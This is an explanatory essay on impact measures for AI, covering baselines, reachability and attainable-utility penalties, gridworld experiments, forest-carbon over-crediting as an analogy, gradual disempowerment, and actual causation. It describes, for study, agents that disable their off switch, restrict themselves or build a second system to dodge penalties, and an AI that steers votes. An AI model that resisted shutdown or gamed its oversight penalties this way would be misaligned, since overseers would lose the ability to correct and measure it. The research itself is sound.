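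The AI can again have a reason to interfere if the baseline is an average over what might happen without it. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a person who walks into a room and has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. The agent should not interfere if the person is going to knock the vase over, and should not break it otherwise. A baseline that averages over both cases doesn't allow this. Suppose a forecaster gave the vote in the running example a 10% chance of passing. In the average world without the AI, options 1 and 2 would each have a 90% chance of being open. If the vote is in fact about to pass and close both options, the AI would count a loss of 1.8 options against that average, and would have a reason to stop the vote.

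The AI needs the particular world in which the vote was going to pass. In a computer simulation, researchers can reproduce that world by rerunning events with the same random numbers. Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to do this anywhere else.

Armstrong and Levinstein avoid the problem by comparing forecasts of the world with and without the AI. If the vote has a 10% chance of passing in both forecasts, it adds nothing to the penalty, whatever the result. But this limits the measure to effects that the AI can predict, and drift is often unpredictable. If nobody foresees that people will forget how to run the food supply, the loss won't appear in either forecast. In 2023, Naiff and Goel still described a formal definition of low impact as elusive.

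### A doomed world and a distant one

A world without the AI can be a poor baseline even if people know exactly what it contains. Suppose an asteroid would have destroyed civilization in year 30. That world has no open options after fifty years, so the AI cannot reduce their number. The AI could deflect the asteroid, take control of every government and leave people with a single option, and the loss-only measure would still be zero.

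The two-way measure would instead count every option that survived as a deviation, so the AI would get the lowest penalty by letting the asteroid hit. Armstrong and Levinstein accept that a single low-impact AI would not deflect an asteroid. They propose using two AIs. One calculates the horizontal aim of a laser and the other the vertical aim, and each has goals that apply only to worlds in which the other is switched off. In those worlds the laser misses, so giving the correct answer has little impact. Both AIs therefore answer correctly, and the laser hits the asteroid. This depends on neither AI finding out that the other is on, which would be difficult to arrange for anything more complicated than a pair of coordinates.

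Even a modest risk of catastrophe without the AI weakens protection. If forecasters put that risk at 30%, no option can have more than a 70% chance of being open in the baseline world. An AI that reduced every option's chance to 70% would then show no loss. Judging an AI against a disaster it prevented makes sense when people are deciding whether to build it, but once it exists, they also need protection from what it does after preventing the disaster.

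The other poor baseline is a world that has diverged too far from ours. Suppose the AI has been running for 300 years. The world without it would have had its own wars, religions and languages, and almost certainly none of the people alive in ours would exist in it. If a religion would have arisen there in year 140, living under its laws would be an option in that world, and its absence from ours would count as a loss even though nobody here has ever heard of it. A way of life that people in our world developed in year 200 and came to love would have no protection, because it never existed in the other world.

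It is hard to see why anyone would owe anything to the world that would have existed without the AI. Cohen's argument for conserving things that people value applies only to things that exist, and Quigley's depends on attachments, which nobody has to a religion that exists only in that other world. The no-AI baseline is most useful in the first years after the AI is switched on, when the two worlds still have mostly the same people and institutions. It becomes harder to estimate and less relevant over time, and no particular year marks when people should stop using it.

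### Estimating what people would have wanted

Since a real AI might change how people vote, a fair comparison would also require knowing what they would have wanted without it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to estimate this on a small scale. Recommender systems choose the posts and videos people see online. A system that maximizes long-term engagement has an incentive to change its users' preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy.

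Carroll and colleagues call the changes that would have happened without the system "natural preference shifts". Ideally, they would find these by observing users who could see and absorb all available content and had full control over how their tastes developed. Since no such users exist, they substitute a recommender that picks items at random. They then measure how far a real recommender has moved someone:

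D = the sum over time of the expected value of (x · u − x · u_safe)

Here x is the item the person chose, u is the person's current preferences, and u_safe is the preferences the person would have had with the random recommender. The product x · u is high when the item suits the person's current preferences. D is therefore large when the person likes the item but would not have liked it after using the random recommender instead.

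The tests used simulated users, whose preferences the researchers could observe directly. The researchers made users with certain tastes more predictable, which gave the recommender an incentive to push them towards those tastes. The table shows how well the chosen items matched each of three sets of preferences.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
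| Maximizes long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Maximizes immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, with penalties for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

For the unrestricted long-term recommender, D is 8.58 (7.49 minus −1.09). The penalties reduce it to 0.71. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but engagement falls from 7.49 to 5.28, about 30%, and a company might not consider that slight. A recommender trained on a learned model of the users, without direct access to their preferences, did almost as well.

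These results show that a system can follow an estimated no-AI baseline when the simulated people are simple and someone knows the right answer. As the paper acknowledges, they don't show that the estimate would be right for real people. The penalized recommender also had an advantage because its training rewarded the same scores the researchers used to judge it. Another weakness is the researchers' choice to treat the random recommender's effects as natural. In the simulation, the random recommender moved users slightly in the opposite direction from the other two systems.

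### What happens when people are paid for a baseline

Suppose the company that runs the AI in the running example also forecasts the world without it. If the company predicts that the trades behind options 4 and 5 would have died out anyway, the loss falls from 2 to 0. The company has a strong incentive to believe this, and nobody can observe the world without the AI to check.

Forest carbon credits show what can happen in that position. Under a scheme called REDD+, projects protect tropical forests and sell credits, each representing one tonne of carbon dioxide kept out of the atmosphere. To calculate how many credits they have earned, developers forecast how much forest would have disappeared without the project. In a statement quoted by Common Dreams, the economist Andreas Kontoleon described the business as "predicting whether someone will chop down a tree, and selling that prediction."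 Developers can sell more credits if they forecast more destruction.

Kontoleon tested those predictions with West, Wunder and colleagues (2023) in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, which studied 26 project sites in six countries. For each site they built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of unprotected areas with a similar history of deforestation, and observed what happened there after the project began. Only six sites showed some evidence of reduced deforestation, and most of those reductions were smaller than the projects had claimed. The final version appeared in *Science*. According to the University of Cambridge's *Millions of carbon credits are generated by overestimating forest preservation*, the study found that 5.4 million of a potential 89 million credits, or 6%, corresponded to real carbon reductions.

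West and colleagues suggest that the forecasts were too high because developers extrapolated from alarming periods and because baselines usually stayed fixed for ten years while conditions changed, both of which can happen without dishonesty. They also suggest that some developers may have inflated the forecasts to make money.

The industry objected. Verra, which certifies many of the projects, called the research "patently unreliable". Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023) made the most detailed case in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*. One of them sat on a Verra advisory group, but several of their criticisms are specific enough to check. Three of the four comparison sites for a project in dense Congolese rainforest were mostly savanna. Removing one filter from the method reversed the result for seven project areas. They also argued that the satellite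 data missed a lot of deforestation, which would make successful projects look like failures, and they found two arithmetic errors. Correcting those errors alone raised the share of genuine credits from 6.1% to 9.8%, which they agreed was still far from 100%.

Permian Global's *Response to West et al. (2023)* raised a more basic objection, that nobody had shown synthetic controls to be more accurate than the developers' methods. That is true, and no study could compare their accuracy directly, because the forest without the project doesn't exist. Researchers can at best check whether different methods give similar results.

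Most forest carbon projects evaluated so far have overstated how much deforestation they prevented. *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 52 projects in 12 countries. About a fifth achieved the reductions they had claimed, according to Down To Earth's *Only 19% of REDD+ tropical forest offsets meet targets*. *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) combined six independent evaluations of 44 projects and estimated that 36 had reduced deforestation, though often by amounts too small to distinguish from chance. Together, the projects had claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evidence supported.

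Swinfield and colleagues, who include West, also tested the complaint about satellite data. Inside the project areas, the satellites detected more deforestation than the projects' own maps showed. The researchers could not repeat the test for the areas that developers had used to make their forecasts, because the projects had not published deforestation rates for them. But those areas were easier to reach than the project forests and had fewer trees to begin with. They lost a median of 0.69% of their forest a year, compared with 0.41% in better-matched areas.

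An AI company forecasting the world without its product would face the same temptation, and its errors would be harder to catch. Forest researchers could at least observe similar land that nobody was protecting. West and colleagues recommend using such comparisons instead of fixed forecasts, but they warn that developers could damage the control sites to make their own projects look better, and that a long project might outlast every suitable site. The equivalent for AI would be a population that AI has not affected. Such populations are already becoming scarce in 2026, because people who never use AI still work for, buy from and vote alongside people who do. An AI powerful enough to threaten humanity's options would probably affect everyone, leaving no control group.

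## A baseline that moves with events

With the moving baseline, the AI compares each action with doing nothing from that point on. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced this baseline to remove the incentive for offsetting. Once the AI has rescued a vase, doing nothing more leaves the vase intact, so the AI no longer gains by breaking it.

Suppose that each event in the running example takes a single step, and that stopping the vote affects only options 1 and 2.

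| What the AI does at one step | Options it closes | Options it opens or saves | Loss-only measure | Two-way measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lets the vote go ahead | none | none | 0 | 0 |
| Stops the vote | none | 1, 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Prevents the drought | none | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Later drains the reservoirs | 3 | none | 1 | 1 |
| Reorganizes the economy | 4, 5 | 12, 13, 14 | 2 | 5 |
| Leaves the reorganization in place | none | none | 0 | 0 |
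| Later reverses the reorganization | 12, 13, 14 | 4, 5 | 3 | 5 |

With a moving baseline, the AI has no reason to stop the vote or bring back the drought. It also has a reason not to reverse the reorganization after people have built their lives around options 12 to 14, because this baseline protects any option that exists at the time, however recently it appeared. Neither of the other baselines protects those options.

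With the moving baseline, the AI is penalized for the loss of options 4 and 5 only once, at the step when it closes them. The next comparison starts from a world without those options, and no later comparison includes them unless someone reopens them. The no-AI baseline also gives a loss of 2 at the step when the options close, but it still gives 2 at a check in year 50.

### Measuring what one step takes away

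To allow for degrees, Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = the highest expected value of γᴺ that an agent can achieve

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, and γ is 1 or slightly less. If γ is 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90. An unreachable state has a reachability of 0. If γ is exactly 1, distance makes no difference, and the measure registers only whether the agent can get there at all.

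Relative reachability is the average loss of reachability over all n states:

d = (1/n) × the sum over states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

Their worked example has two vases, which gives four states: both intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. An agent that breaks the first vase can no longer reach the state with both intact or the state with only the second broken. It has lost two of the four states, so d is 1/2. Breaking both would put three of the four out of reach and make d 3/4.

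Attainable utility, which Turner and colleagues proposed, replaces states with goals. If V(x) is the most reward an agent could collect for a goal starting from x, then over m goals

d = (1/m) × the sum over goals of |V(baseline) − V(current)|

In these original forms, relative reachability counts only losses, while attainable utility counts gains as well, though designers can use either formula both ways. The goals used to measure attainable utility need not be ones that anybody has. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random and found that five were enough in one of their small test worlds, because damage that interferes with one goal tends to interfere with many. This is encouraging because an AI will never have a complete list of humanity's options, but a random sample of goals might miss something that matters only to people.

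The third measure in Krakovna's comparison, unreachability, is 1 − R(current; baseline), the difficulty of getting back to the baseline world.

A comparison made immediately after each step would miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it hits the ground a broken vase is what doing nothing would produce. The remedy is the inaction rollout, a forecast of what happens if the AI does nothing from then on. The AI makes one forecast from the world after its action and another from the world in which it did not act, then compares the two. For each state or goal, Krakovna and colleagues combine the values along a forecast into one number:

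rollout value = (1 − γ) × (V₀ + γV₁ + γ²V₂ + …)

Here Vₖ is the value k steps into the forecast, and γ, now below 1, sets how quickly later steps lose weight.

Turner and colleagues give an example of how much a comparison without rollouts can understate an action's effect. An agent will shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps, and its only auxiliary goal is to stay on. The penalty for disabling the switch at the first step is only 1, because an agent that did nothing then could still disable it at the second. If the comparison were with actually shutting down, the penalty would be 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the paper's usual γ of 0.996. Their agent without rollouts did disable the switch.

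### The gridworld experiments

In a paper released in 2018 and revised in 2019, Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of the three baselines and three measures in three small worlds. Each world exposes one fault: taking a person's meal off a conveyor belt (Sushi), putting a rescued vase back on its belt (Vase), or irreversibly pushing a box into a corner (Box).

The agents learned by trial and error over 10,000 episodes. For each penalty, the researchers tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that performed best. They averaged the results over 20 random seeds and scaled them so that 1 represented the desired behavior and 0 the faulty behavior.

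| World | Present-state baseline | No-AI baseline | Moving baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0 with relative reachability and attainable utility; no interference with unreachability | Near 1 with every measure | Near 1 with every measure |
| Vase | Good with every measure | 0 with discounted unreachability and relative reachability; mixed for loss-only attainable utility; offsetting with every two-way version | Good with every measure |
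| Box | Near 1 with relative reachability and attainable utility; 0 with unreachability | The same | The same |

Unreachability passed the Sushi test with the present-state baseline only by accident. Because the belt kept moving, the agent could never return to the starting world. The penalty therefore stayed at its maximum of 1 whatever the agent did, so it could not influence the agent's choices. The same insensitivity made the measure useless in Box.

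Two of the tests, Sushi and Vase, in effect checked that the penalty did no harm, because an agent with no penalty already scored 0.8 in Sushi and 0.98 in Vase. A penalty greatly improved the agent's behavior only in Box, where the agent with no penalty scored 0.

Relative reachability also avoided all three faults when it used the no-AI baseline instead of the moving one, as long as it counted only losses and ignored distance (γ = 1). Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so this version did not penalize it and the agent had nothing to offset. For a civilization, though, ignoring distance would mean treating an option as open even if recovering it would take a thousand years.

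These agents had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing, which an AI in society would lack. The researchers also chose β by checking which value produced the behavior they wanted, and nobody could test an AI that way against the next fifty years of history.

### Larger worlds and later work

The exact form of relative reachability compares every state with every other, so the number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the number of states. Attainable utility was easier to extend to large environments. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied it to SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. The agents earned rewards for building or removing certain patterns, and the researchers counted damage to green patterns, which the rewards did not cover. The penalty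 used a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from the agent's observations as it moved at random.

The penalty's effect varied by task. In the only task where the world kept changing on its own, the penalized agent did 39% as much damage as an unpenalized one and earned 11% more reward. In one static task, it did 28% as much damage. In a more crowded version of that task, it did 63% as much and earned less reward, and in a third static task it did about three quarters as much. When the researchers raised the weight on the penalty far enough, the agent stopped moving.

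The researchers also trained an agent with a penalty for any difference from the starting world. It did less damage than the attainable-utility agent in two of the static tasks, but in the changing world it usually earned no reward. They scored damage by comparing the final green patterns with those that would have existed if the world had evolved without the agent, even though the attainable-utility agent had learned with a moving baseline.

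More recent work mostly uses the idea as one part of a larger design. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the moving baseline for an agent that imagines the consequences of its actions before taking them. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks an attainable-utility penalty above the agent's task but below keeping its off switch working. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies a similar penalty to language-model agents, using scores from overseers instead of auxiliary goals.

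*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that researchers have mostly measured the side effects of language-model agents instead of training agents to avoid them. For example, *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of runs, the agent did something unauthorized, such as writing to the wrong record. The rate was 38.8% when the request was ambiguous. This benchmark compares what the agent did with what the user authorized, so it doesn't need a forecast of a world without the agent. That works for a calendar, but no one can list in advance every change to society that people would authorize.

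### When the damage becomes the default

Rollouts penalize the AI in advance for delayed effects, but then give it no reason to prevent them. Victoria Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020), illustrates this problem with two cases in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*.

The first case is the agent that opens a door on its way to the store. With the moving baseline, it no longer has a reason to close the door behind it, because once the door is open, it would stay open if the agent did nothing.

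In the second case, an agent driving along a straight road must accelerate to reach its destination. Further along, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. When the agent accelerates, doing nothing more would kill the pedestrian in the rollout, so the agent is penalized for that death whether or not it later brakes. At the next step, hitting the pedestrian is already the default, so driving on adds no penalty. Braking would change the outcome and probably incur a penalty of its own, so the agent runs the light.

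The same thing can happen in the running example. Suppose the AI reorganizes the economy in year 10, and this starts a decline that will close option 5 in year 25. If the forecast is good, the AI is penalized in year 10 for the loss of option 5. In year 20, the AI could still easily save the option, but the baseline of doing nothing now includes the decline, so the AI gets no credit for saving it. Under a two-way measure, saving it adds a penalty of 1.

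Krakovna describes this as a trade-off. A rule that never rewards an agent for undoing its own effects avoids bad offsetting, such as breaking a rescued vase, but also rules out good offsetting, such as braking. She would either go back to the no-AI baseline and rely on the task reward to protect the effects people asked for, or restart that baseline whenever the agent earns a reward.

Naiff and Goel consider an intermediate version, in which the AI chooses a plan for a fixed period and compares it with doing nothing over that period. The AI would have a reason to close the door before the period ended. It would also have some reason to undo its good effects, but only recent ones. They think this may be acceptable, because reversing something done long ago is more dangerous when other people have made decisions that depend on it. The length of the period matters a great deal, because a decline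 that takes longer than the period would still not be counted.

A harder problem is that doing nothing can be disastrous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where letting go of the wheel at any moment means a crash. The agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would spill it anyway. The moving baseline therefore protects people less as they come to depend more on an AI. If an AI that has run the food supply for thirty years stopped today, people might go hungry and lose most of their options, so almost anything it does while keeping them fed looks harmless by comparison.

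A different default might help. In a comment on Krakovna's post, Alex Turner suggests training a simpler policy to represent normal behavior and comparing the AI with that. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a proposal by the researcher Vanessa Kosoy in which the reference is an agent that always hands the decision to a human. Kosoy uses this reference to judge performance rather than side effects, but it would suit an AI that people can still replace. It would not help with an AI that runs the food supply once nobody else knows how to run it.

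### An agent that restricts itself

In his July 2020 post *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline*, Stuart Armstrong points out another odd incentive. An agent is dynamically inconsistent if it would give up some reward now to limit what it can choose later. His example is a robot that earns a reward for reaching a blue button. The robot incurs an attainable-utility penalty whenever a step changes how quickly it could reach a red button, which it has no goal of pressing.

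The direct route to the blue button takes 8 steps and passes within 3 squares of the red one. A detour of 46 steps never comes closer than 7 squares. Armstrong then lets the robot disable its own ability to move south, towards the red button, for a number of turns. The robot incurs one penalty for disabling this move, which it was never going to make. After that, it can walk straight to the blue button without further penalty, because no step along the way changes how soon it could reach the red one.

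Armstrong shows that the present-state and no-AI baselines create the same incentive, so it comes from the measure rather than from moving the baseline. The measure depends on what the agent itself could do, and the agent can change that by restricting itself. One reply to his post notes that this could even be welcome if the agent ends up with only the narrow power it needs for its task.

A measure of what *people* could do is less vulnerable, because an AI that restricts itself usually leaves people's abilities unchanged. The exception is options that people have only with the AI's help. Naiff and Goel describe a related loophole, in which an agent penalized for increasing its own abilities can instead build a second system that has them. Measuring human options would not close that loophole unless the second system's power counted as a loss for people.

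### Two percent a year

Suppose a regulator resets the baseline each January and lets an AI close up to 2% of the options open at that time. An AI that uses its whole allowance every year for fifty years never breaks the rule, but 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, of the original options remain.

| Loss allowed per year | Left after 10 years | Left after 50 years | Left after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 95% | 78% | 61% |
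| 1% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 2% | 82% | 36% | 13% |
| 5% | 60% | 8% | 1% |

To keep 90% of the original options for fifty years, the regulator would have to limit losses to about 0.2% a year, which is probably smaller than the error in any estimate of how many options a society has. A count of all options would not show the loss of original options if new ones opened at the same rate.

Krakovna's formula has no such allowance. If the AI closes 64 options out of 100, the total penalty is 64β, whether it closes them together or one at a time. But the AI can still close all 64 as long as each closure adds more task reward than penalty, and it never has to compare the final result with the world it started from.

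Forecasts can also miss small losses. In the food supply example, each day's comparison is between running the system for one more day and stopping now. One more day makes almost no difference to how many people remember how to run it themselves. With an exact forecast, the AI would receive a tiny penalty for that difference every day, and the penalties would add up over thirty years. A realistic forecast would round most of them to zero.

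Fisheries scientists have made a similar mistake. In *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries* (1995), Daniel Pauly argued that each generation of scientists treated the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measured decline from there. Stocks had shrunk by the time the next generation started work, and that generation used the smaller stocks as its baseline. Species could therefore disappear gradually without anyone recording the full loss.

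Later researchers tested the idea. Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues (2005) interviewed 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California. The oldest named about five times as many depleted species as the youngest. But older people might remember the past as better than it was. Sarah Papworth and colleagues (2009) argued that interviews can demonstrate the syndrome only when independent data confirm that the environment changed. They compared villagers' memories in Yorkshire with bird records and found evidence that generations differed and that people forgot changes within their own lifetimes.

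An AI with a moving baseline would have this syndrome by design. Fishers lose track because people retire and die. The AI could keep a complete record of every option that has ever been open, but under its rule it would compare only with the options open today.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that such drift could end in catastrophe. Economies, cultures and states have served people partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes and take part. As AI replaces that participation, existing trends and incentives could be enough to erode human influence over these systems, even without a sudden breakthrough or a hostile AI.

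A moving baseline would be poorly suited to detecting this kind of loss of control. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) points out that no single agent or event causes it. As with rival systems under the no-AI baseline, each AI can forecast that a competitor would do the same work in its place, and so report that it closed no options.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. Strikes, elections or economic crises could interrupt that progress. This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would become complete, but a decline that stopped halfway would still have closed many options, and the moving baseline would not count those losses.

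People might also notice the decline and act, especially if they had honest AI advisers to warn them. But noticing would not be enough if any company or government that held back alone would lose out to its rivals. The advisers would also need to compare the present with the world several decades earlier, and an adviser that used only a moving baseline would never make that comparison.

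## Deciding whether the AI caused a change

Each of the three baselines counts the options that differ between two worlds, but the count does not show who caused the difference. With the present-state baseline, the vote on options 1 and 2 counts against the AI even if the AI played no part in it. With the no-AI and moving baselines, an AI can cause a loss that would have happened anyway and still get a score of zero.

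Suppose the AI in the running example published a briefing before the vote, and the briefing persuaded the majority to close options 1 and 2. A newspaper had a campaign ready with the same message, but its editors dropped it when the briefing came out. If the AI had stayed silent, the newspaper would have run the campaign and the vote would have gone the same way. Options 1 and 2 close with or without the AI, so the no-AI baseline shows no loss. The moving baseline doesn't show one either, because the vote would also have gone the same way if the AI had done nothing at the moment of the briefing. Neither baseline reflects the fact that the AI's briefing persuaded the majority and the newspaper's campaign never ran.

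An event is an actual cause of an outcome if it in fact brought that outcome about, even if something else would have done so otherwise. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have spent decades trying to define actual causation precisely.

### The but-for test

Courts usually begin with the but-for test, under which an act caused an injury if the injury would not have happened without the act. By this test the AI did not cause the vote to pass, because the vote would have passed anyway. The newspaper's plans did not cause it either, because the briefing would still have persuaded people without them.

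The problem is preemption, in which one event brings about an outcome before a backup can. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses a standard example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it just before Billy's would have. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, but she clearly broke it. The competitor that would have reorganized the economy a few months later plays the same role as Billy.

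### Structural causal models

To do better, we need to describe how the events depend on each other. A structural causal model does this with variables and equations. For the briefing, four variables are enough:

- B is 1 if the AI publishes its briefing, and 0 if not.
- R is 1 if the newspaper has a campaign ready.
- N is 1 if the newspaper runs the campaign.
- V is 1 if the vote closes options 1 and 2.

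Factors outside the model determine B and R. Two equations determine the rest:

N = R × (1 − B)

V = max(B, N)

The newspaper runs its campaign if it has one ready and the AI stays silent. The vote passes if either the AI's briefing or the newspaper's campaign reaches the voters. In this case, the AI gave its briefing (B = 1) and the newspaper had a campaign ready (R = 1), so the newspaper did not run its campaign (N = 0) and the vote passed (V = 1).

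The equations run in one direction, like instructions in a computer program. To find out what would have happened otherwise, we replace one variable's equation with a fixed value and recalculate whatever depends on it. Setting B to 0 makes N equal to 1, and V is still 1. This is the but-for test in symbols, and it fails because removing the briefing also brings in the campaign.

### The modified Halpern-Pearl definition

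Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of actual cause in 2001. They revised it in 2005 to deal with a counterexample that Pearl and a colleague, Hopkins, had found. Halpern's 2015 version is simpler. An event, or a set of events, is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. There is some set of other variables (possibly empty) such that, if we hold them at the values they actually had and change the event, the outcome no longer happens.
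3. No smaller part of the event meets the first two conditions.

The third condition removes irrelevant details. Without it, if dropping a match caused a fire, then dropping a match and sneezing would also count as a cause.

| Condition | The briefing (B = 1) | The newspaper's readiness (R = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Both happened | Yes: B = 1 and V = 1 | Yes: R = 1 and V = 1 |
| The outcome changes with some variables held fixed | Yes: hold N at 0 and set B to 0, and V = max(0, 0) = 0 | No: set R to 0, and V is still 1 because B is 1 |
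| Nothing smaller would do | Yes: it is a single event | Does not arise |

So the briefing, not the newspaper's readiness to campaign, is an actual cause of the vote's result. We can hold N at 0 because the newspaper printed nothing and so could not have persuaded anyone.

Halpern's main change is the restriction to actual values. Earlier versions also allowed false suppositions, which led to odd results. Suppose one person loads a gun that nobody fires, and someone else shoots a prisoner dead. The 2001 definition counted loading the unused gun as a cause of his death.

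An AI could use the new definition to calculate its loss by counting the closed options for which its own actions were an actual cause. In the running example it would count options 1, 2, 4 and 5, so its loss would be 4, compared with 2 under the no-AI baseline. Options 4 and 5 would count even though a competitor would otherwise have closed them, because the competitor did not in fact do so.

The AI could reduce this score by withholding the briefing. The newspaper would then win the vote, and the options would close without the AI causing it. This saves no options, so someone who cares only about which futures remain open may see no point in the score. But the score does give the AI a reason to stay out of decisions it might otherwise steer. The drawback is that voters lose a briefing that may have been accurate and useful. It is a separate question whether a vote that follows an honest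 briefing is still the voters' own decision.

### When two causes are each enough

Now suppose the newspaper runs its campaign regardless of the briefing, and either would have carried the vote alone. The vote is then overdetermined. B and N are both 1, and changing only one of them leaves V at 1, even if we hold the other at its actual value, because that value is now 1. Changing both is the only way to prevent the result, so under Halpern's definition the briefing and the campaign together are the cause, and each is "part of a cause".

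The AI could easily escape a penalty that applied only to whole causes by acting wherever other people's actions were already enough to bring about the same change. The penalty therefore has to cover parts of causes too, but one of Halpern's examples shows that this still leaves a gap. Company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die.

| Amount that kills the fish | Is company A a cause? | Is company B a cause? |
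|---|---|---|
| 120 kg | Yes | Yes |
| 80 kg | Yes | No |
| 50 kg | Part of a cause | Part of a cause |

If the threshold is 80 kilograms, A's pollution is enough on its own and B's is not, so B is not even part of a cause. An AI in B's position could, without penalty, add its influence to a decision that was already certain. Halpern says that in law, one would typically want to treat B as contributing, and suggests handling such cases with degrees of blame.

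### Failing to act

In the running example, the AI prevents the drought. Suppose it could have built the reservoirs but didn't, and option 3 closed. Let D be 1 if the rains fail, A be 1 if the AI builds reservoirs, and L be 1 if option 3 is lost:

L = D × (1 − A)

The rains failed and the AI did nothing, so D was 1 and A was 0. Changing either value would have saved the option. The drought and the AI's inaction are therefore both causes of the loss. Counting inaction as a cause removes a weakness of the no-AI baseline, which gives a perfect score to an AI that does nothing about a preventable drought.

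Unfortunately, the same equation describes the vote. If the AI had the power to stop the vote, options 1 and 2 closed both because a majority supported the proposal and because the AI let the vote go ahead. An AI that counted every loss it caused, including losses through inaction, would have a reason to stop the vote. This is the interference that made the present-state baseline unattractive.

*Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013) discusses a case in which a homeowner goes on vacation in hot weather, her neighbor does not water her flowers, and they die. Some philosophers deny that omissions are ever causes. Others think they always are, which makes every neighbor on the street a cause of the flowers' death. A third group gives omissions a secondary status. On a fourth view, whether the neighbor's omission was a cause depends on whether he was supposed to water the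 flowers, perhaps because he had promised to.

That last view suits an AI best. If the AI runs the region's water supply and has a duty to prepare for dry years, its failure to build reservoirs caused the loss of option 3. If nobody gave it authority over elections, its failure to stop the vote did not cause the loss of options 1 and 2. But the AI can apply this view only if it knows what it is supposed to do.

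### Norms and defaults

Halpern and Hitchcock build such expectations into the theory by ranking possible worlds from more to less normal. To show that an event was a cause, we have to imagine a world in which the event was different and the outcome did not happen, and their rule requires that world to be at least as normal as the actual one. If the neighbor had promised to water the flowers, a world in which he waters them is at least as normal as ours, so his failure to water them was a cause. It was not a cause if he had no reason to water them, because a world in which he does so is then less normal than ours.

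People do seem more likely to say that someone caused a problem if that person broke a rule. Knobe and Fraser (2008) told participants about a receptionist who ran out of pens after a professor and an administrative assistant each took one. Only assistants were allowed to take them. Participants rated the claim that each person caused the problem on a scale from −3 to 3, with averages of 2.2 for the professor and −1.2 for the assistant. Sytsma and colleagues (2010) found a smaller gap, 4.05 against 2.51 on a scale from 1 to 7. When they changed the story so that professors were allowed to take pens too, the assistant's rating rose to 3.53, although she had done nothing different. Such intuitions can affect court cases because, as *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) points out, decisions about legal causation often rest on common sense.

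The theory needs something like this ranking because equations alone can give the wrong answer. Suppose an AI builds a reservoir and then, only because the reservoir is there, diverts the river that used to water the region. Farming continues, and the AI claims to have saved it. The equations have the same form as those for the briefing. If we hold the diversion fixed and remove the reservoir, farming ends, so the reservoir counts as an actual cause of farming's survival. Halpern and Hitchcock describe bodyguards who do the same with an antidote and a poison, and report that most people would not give them credit. In their account, a world where someone adds the poison without the antidote is too abnormal to count as evidence.

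### How the baseline comes back

Ranking worlds by normality requires a standard of what is normal. Halpern and Hitchcock mention two standards that some philosophers prefer to moral and social norms. In the first, the default is the system's state at some starting time, so any change is a departure. This is the idea behind the present-state baseline. In the second, the default is how the system would develop if nothing disturbed it. This is close to the no-AI baseline, or to the moving baseline if the question is what happens from now on.

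The choice of default can reverse the conclusion that the AI's briefing caused the change. That conclusion relied on an imagined world in which the AI stayed silent and so did the newspaper, although it was ready to publish. The default determines whether that world is normal enough to count as evidence.

| What counts as normal | Is the imagined world normal enough? | Did the briefing cause the result? |
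|---|---|---|
| Nobody campaigns, as on the day the AI was switched on | Yes | Yes |
| A newspaper with a campaign ready runs it unless something stops it | No, because the newspaper stays silent for no reason | No |
| The AI publishes a briefing before every vote | No, because the AI is silent | No |

The last row is the most worrying in the long run. Halpern and Hitchcock use the example of a fire that needed both a match and oxygen. People name the match as the cause and treat the oxygen as a background condition, because oxygen is always there. In a laboratory chamber that normally contains no oxygen, they would name the oxygen too. An AI that briefs voters before every election for thirty years becomes like the ever-present oxygen. As its briefings become normal, the default drifts, just as the list of options can, and fewer and fewer results count as things the AI caused, even though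 its influence is greater than ever.

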